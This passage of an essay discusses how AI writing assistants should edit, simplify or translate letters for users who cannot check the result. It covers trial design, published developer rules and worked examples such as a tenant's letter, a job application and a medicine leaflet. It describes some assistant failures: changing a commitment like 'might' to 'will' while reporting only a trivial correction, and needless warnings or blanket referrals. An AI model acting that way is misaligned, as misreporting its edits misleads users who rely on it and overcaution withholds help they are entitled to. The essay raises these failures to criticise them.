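Hits of 4 and 7 out of 10 from two individuals would mean very little, since a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Suppose the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every judgement came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be

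*n* = 7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If each person judges 10 planted errors, fewer people are needed, but not ten times fewer, because some people catch more errors than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, *n* rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 264 judgements. That takes 27 people in each group.

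The trial would need more people to show that the questions do not cause many extra false alarms. It would need about 56 people in each group, or 112 in all, to rule out a rise from 20% to 30% with the same power and a one-sided 5% test. If one in five drops out, it should start with 140.

Dyslexia, low literacy and limited English cause different difficulties, so a trial would need about 420 people to support conclusions about each group. That is close to the 416 in Shi and colleagues' study, but about twenty times the number who tested LaMPost or Kim and colleagues' paraphrasing aids. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and a pilot should measure it before the trial.

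The study would need fewer people if each person reviewed more letters. Recchia and colleagues could manage with 106 people partly because each answered 48 questions, but 48 letters would be a lot to ask of someone who finds writing hard. Five short letters, averaging two planted errors and two harmless rewordings each, would supply the 10 judgements of each kind. Some letters should contain no planted errors, so that participants cannot assume every letter has one.

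### Consent and debriefing

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, and that they did not tell participants about withdrawing or how the study would use their data. A trial with the tenant needs all four safeguards. A long printed consent form would not be enough, because someone who cannot check an assistant's letter may not be able to check the form either.

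The researchers should explain the trial aloud in plain words, in the participant's first language if necessary, and leave a recording of the explanation. They can then use teach-back, asking the participant to say what will happen, who will read the letters and how to stop taking part.

Planted errors make consent harder. Concealing them completely deceives people who already depend on others to tell them what a text says, but describing them in detail will make everyone look for them. A reasonable compromise is for the researchers to say at the start that the assistant makes mistakes and that they may have added some, without saying where or what kind. This warning will probably make both groups more careful than they would be at home. The trial may therefore overestimate how often they detect errors in everyday use, but the comparison between the groups should be less affected.

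No letter should leave the study before the debriefing, even if the participant has chosen to send it. At the debriefing, the researchers should go through every planted error aloud, including the ones the participant caught, and offer a correct copy of any letter the person wants to send. The letters may be about debts or illness, so the researchers should remove names and addresses before a fluent reader sees them. They should pay participants by the hour, because a fixed fee for an estimated 60 minutes would give the slowest readers the lowest hourly rate.

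Participants may be embarrassed to learn what they missed and may blame themselves, as some blind users did in Sakib and colleagues' interviews. The researchers should tell them plainly that the errors were deliberate and meant to be hard to notice.

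## What an assistant should do by default

Until someone runs such a trial, developers still have to decide how an assistant should treat a letter when it knows nothing about the writer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models to follow.

### What developers have written

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) to train its Claude models. According to the document, Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point out the second but not necessarily fix it.

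OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a stricter rule for editing. An assistant that translates or reformats a text "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond what the user or developer requested. In OpenAI's example, a programmer asks for type labels on some code that finds the smallest number in a list. The code starts its search from 0, so it gives the wrong answer when every number is positive. The assistant should add the labels and leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should also tell the programmer about the bug, but if the output goes straight into another program, it should not mention it.

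This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Both companies also ask for honesty about doubt. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and they count selective emphasis as deception. By that standard, an assistant that changes "might" to "will" but reports only the apostrophe it added deceives the tenant, even though the report is true. OpenAI wants the assistant to express doubt whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. It also wants the assistant to disclose anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", starting with the main points if there are many.

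Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. The tenant would probably endorse relying on an assistant to correct apostrophes, but not to decide whether to leave.

### What the rules leave open

The programmer in OpenAI's example can read the code and judge the warning. Several of OpenAI's other examples also depend on what the user can do. An assistant that is unsure whether it counted a poem's syllables correctly should tell the user "you may want to double check". If a photograph of a pill bottle is blurred, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine, and if glare hides part of a document, it should ask the user to move the page or read it aloud. But a blind user may have photographed the pill bottle because they cannot read the label.

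The exception for output that goes into another program also matters because many people correct their spelling by pressing a button in an email program. The program's developer may have told the model to return only the corrected text, which leaves the model no way to warn the user. The developer would have to build the warning into the program, and until then the model can safely make only very small edits.

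OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with its output, and that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow the rules. A user can therefore learn from these documents what counts as a failure, but not how often to expect one.

### What interpreters and copyeditors do

People have long depended on interpreters whose work they cannot check. Codes of conduct commonly require interpreters to convey everything the speaker says, add nothing, and correct their own mistakes. An interpreter who does not understand a phrase asks the speaker what it means.

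Copyeditors have more freedom. They usually correct spelling and punctuation without asking, but they ask the author when the meaning is in doubt. They would not need to ask about "I might move out", because its meaning is clear.

An assistant can follow the interpreter's rule when it translates and the copyeditor's rule when it corrects. Neither rule quite fits simplification, which requires replacing difficult words and sometimes leaving things out. When an assistant simplifies a text, it should keep the text's commitments and tell the reader about anything it omitted.

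A copyeditor's query also assumes an author who can judge the wording, so the tenant needs a question about intent instead.

The duty to correct one's own errors transfers more easily to an assistant. If the assistant notices the change to "will" after the tenant has copied the letter, it should immediately say, "I made a mistake. The letter says you have decided to leave. Have you sent it?" The assistant may lose some approval, but the tenant may still have time to ring the landlord.

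### When it is reasonable to rely on someone

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is often rational to trust a person one cannot check. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless, based on evidence the patient could not understand. Hardwig argues that the patient can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to think the doctor has good reasons for believing it. A patient who insisted on thinking it through alone would probably end up with a worse-informed belief.

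Hardwig adds that the patient's reasons are about the doctor and are not evidence about the heart. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that people depend on experts but rejects the claim that this leaves them without evidence. On either view, the patient needs some reason to trust this doctor.

Fluent prose is a poor reason to trust an assistant. Good results in a test by independent researchers, on the same kind of task and with users like the tenant, would be a better one. Hardwig notes that relying on one expert to check another only extends the dependence, and that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. If one model edits a letter and a second approves it without comparing it with the original, the chain doesn't end with anyone who has the evidence.

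He also lists reasons not to defer to an expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, lie, refuse to admit a mistake or cover for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument. People have some similar reasons to doubt assistants, because training can reward assistants for approval and models tend to accept their own errors as correct. An assistant that readily admits mistakes removes one of these reasons.

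Hardwig's argument also limits how far the tenant should defer. The tenant is the expert on what the letter should say, so the assistant should defer to the tenant on that.

Not every check needs an expert. Hardwig would believe a service station attendant who said his oil was fine, because checking oil is simple. Anyone who reads English well can also easily check whether a letter says "might" or "will". A neighbour could do it, although the tenant may not want a neighbour to know about the move.

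### The smallest edit or a fuller rewrite

Someone who asks an assistant to "fix" a letter may want the spelling corrected or the writing improved. An assistant that makes the smallest possible edit is less likely to change the meaning, and the letter still sounds like its author.

Many people use an assistant because they struggle to word things clearly. The dyslexic adults who tested LaMPost liked its rewriting feature best, despite its errors. A recruiter may reject an application with perfect spelling if the sentences are hard to follow, so an assistant that corrected only the spelling would be taking the applicant's request too literally. A small edit can also leave a draft so unclear that the reader misunderstands it.

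An assistant can, in principle, satisfy both sides by changing the words while keeping the commitments. Supporters of small edits can reply that current software does not do this reliably enough. Even with a checklist, one judge in Kaliutau's experiment approved some passages whose meaning had changed.

This is a good argument for making the smallest edit when the user asks for a correction, or when the assistant cannot ask what they want. The argument is weaker when the user has asked for a better letter, because a small edit would give them much less than they wanted. If the request could mean either, the assistant can correct the spelling and offer, in one sentence, to make the letter read better, which is easier for a slow reader than comparing two full versions.

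### One standard or adaptation to the user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models can answer less accurately when given more information about the user, which is the first reason to treat everyone alike. An assistant that guesses that a user has a disability could cause similar harm, and the guess would often be wrong.

Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users have dyslexia, and 60 of them send messages with several misspellings. Suppose 20% of the other 900, or 180 people, do the same because they are in a hurry or typing on a phone. If the assistant guessed that everyone who sent such messages had dyslexia, it would be wrong about three-quarters of them. It would also miss 40 people with dyslexia, some of whom may have used a spell checker. These numbers are invented, but guesses about a minority easily go wrong in this way.

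Privacy is another concern. If the assistant stores its guess, it creates a record about the user's health that the user never agreed to. Someone looking over the user's shoulder at work might also learn of the guess from an offer of "dyslexia-friendly" text.

However, treating everyone identically can serve people very unequally. For example, whether a flag is worthwhile depends on how fluently the person reads. Waiting for users to state a need also leaves out those who do not know they have dyslexia or would rather not say.

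The assistant can avoid much of this problem by asking everyone about their preferences instead of their conditions. "Would you like me to read the changes aloud?" suits someone with dyslexia, someone with tired eyes and someone who is cooking. A stored preference for speech also reveals much less than a stored diagnosis.

OpenAI lets context shift an assistant's defaults for tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override its defaults for truthfulness, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The same distinction can guide an assistant's guesses about a user. An assistant that sees several misspellings could reasonably use shorter sentences in its own reply, since the user can easily ask for more, but it should not leave out information or simplify the user's letter. Askell and Carlsmith also object to an assistant that does "a watered-down version of the task" without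 explaining why.

The accuracy of an edit should not depend on the assistant's guess about how well the user reads. The assistant can compare every edit with its original before returning it, because this takes computing time but none of the reader's attention. If it does this for everyone, nobody has to disclose a disability to get a faithful edit.

### Protection or autonomy

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is quitting a job tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home. OpenAI approves of a reply that mentions this goal and suggests alternatives before drafting anything, and it counts simply writing the letter as a violation. An assistant could treat the tenant's plan to move the same way.

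Asking one question before a user resigns or gives up a home has some merit, because these decisions can be hard to undo and the question takes little time. A good friend might ask it. OpenAI also wants the assistant to respect the user's decision once the user has understood the concern.

A person who struggles with reading may have had relatives checking their letters for years. If the assistant keeps questioning their plans or sending them to a helper, it takes away the independence they wanted it to give them. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid needless warnings, too many questions on simple tasks, and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may start to confirm everything automatically.

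The conflict is smaller if the assistant asks what the user means and lets them judge whether the plan is wise. Asking the tenant "Do you mean that you will leave?" gives them control over the letter. A tenant who gives notice without knowing it has not made a choice for anyone to respect. The assistant should rarely ask "Are you sure you should leave?", because that questions the choice itself. If it knows something important that the user may have overlooked, such as the point about savings in the resignation example, it can write the letter first and mention the point once underneath.

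Users should also be able to turn the questions off. One objection is that people who cannot see an assistant's errors do not know what protection they are giving up. The assistant can reduce this risk by keeping the original wording wherever it would otherwise have asked, rather than treating this setting as permission to guess. The letter will then be less polished.

### Four requests

For the tenant's first request, the assistant should add one apostrophe without asking a question or flagging anything. Saying "I corrected one spelling" is enough. A letter that says only that the tenant might leave does not need a person to check it.

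If the tenant then asks for a firmer letter, the assistant can write, "Please fix the damp. If you don't, I might move out in March." This is firmer but still leaves the decision open. If the tenant wants something stronger, the assistant should ask whether they have decided to go. If they have, the assistant should explain in a sentence that the letter could now count as formal notice, and suggest that a housing adviser read it before it goes out.

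The other three requests use these invented texts:

| Request | Original | Keeps the commitments | Changes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a job application | I was helping the manager with weekly orders. I know Excel a little. I can start in May if my visa arrive. | I helped the manager with the weekly orders and know a little Excel. I can start in May if my visa arrives. | I managed the weekly orders and am proficient in Excel. I can start in May. |
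| Simplify a medicine leaflet | Take one tablet twice daily with food. Discontinue use and contact your doctor if a rash develops. | Take one tablet two times a day, with food. If you get a rash, stop taking the tablets and contact your doctor. | Take two tablets a day with food. If you get a rash, contact your doctor. |
| Correct a message to a friend | cant make it tonite soz, maybe tmrw? | Can't make it tonight, soz. Maybe tomorrow? | Sorry, I can't make it tonight. Let's meet tomorrow. |

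#### The job application

The applicant wants to sound employable, so correcting only the grammar would not be enough. But the version in the last column claims a job the applicant did not do and a skill they may not have, and it hides the visa problem, all of which an interviewer could discover.

The assistant can make the application stronger by asking for facts. If it asks "What have you done in Excel?", the applicant might say that they kept the stock list for a year, which is true and more persuasive than "proficient". One or two such questions, preferably in the applicant's first language, are worth their time.

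The assistant should then summarise in that language what the application claims: some help with orders, a little Excel, and a start in May that depends on the visa. If it has strengthened any claim, it should flag it separately. The applicant can check these facts without judging the English. Tone is harder for them to check, so if the job matters a lot, the assistant could suggest showing the application to a fluent speaker who knows the trade. If the employer wants a sample of the applicant's own writing, the assistant should say that a rewritten sample could mislead the employer.

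#### The medicine leaflet

As with the landlord's notice, the assistant cannot find out what the leaflet means by asking the reader. It can ask which part they need first, but it should still keep every dose, limit, condition and warning. If it shortens the first sentence to "Two tablets a day", a reader could take both at once. The last version also omits the instruction to stop taking the tablets.

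The assistant should keep the original text beside the simpler version so that the user can show the original to someone. If a sentence could mean two things, the assistant should give both meanings. If it cannot read part of a label in a photograph, it should ask for another photograph instead of asking the user to read the label.

When a dose, a warning or a combination with another medicine remains unclear, the assistant should send the reader to a pharmacist before they take the tablets. It can suggest a question, such as "I take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening. Is that right?", so that the pharmacist can correct the plan. Telling the reader to ask a professional about everything would be less useful. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to care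 more about covering itself than about helping.

#### The casual message

The message to a friend needs only its spelling corrected. "Soz" can stay because it is slang, and "maybe" should stay because the writer has not promised to meet tomorrow. The assistant has no reason to ask a question, flag anything or suggest showing the text to someone else.

A casual message can still have serious consequences. Suppose a parent writes, "I can get Sam from school today so can you do it?" The request makes sense only if the parent meant "can't". OpenAI gives a forgotten "not" as an example of a mistake that calls for special care. The assistant should ask, "Do you mean you can't get Sam?", because if it guesses wrong, Sam may be left waiting at school.
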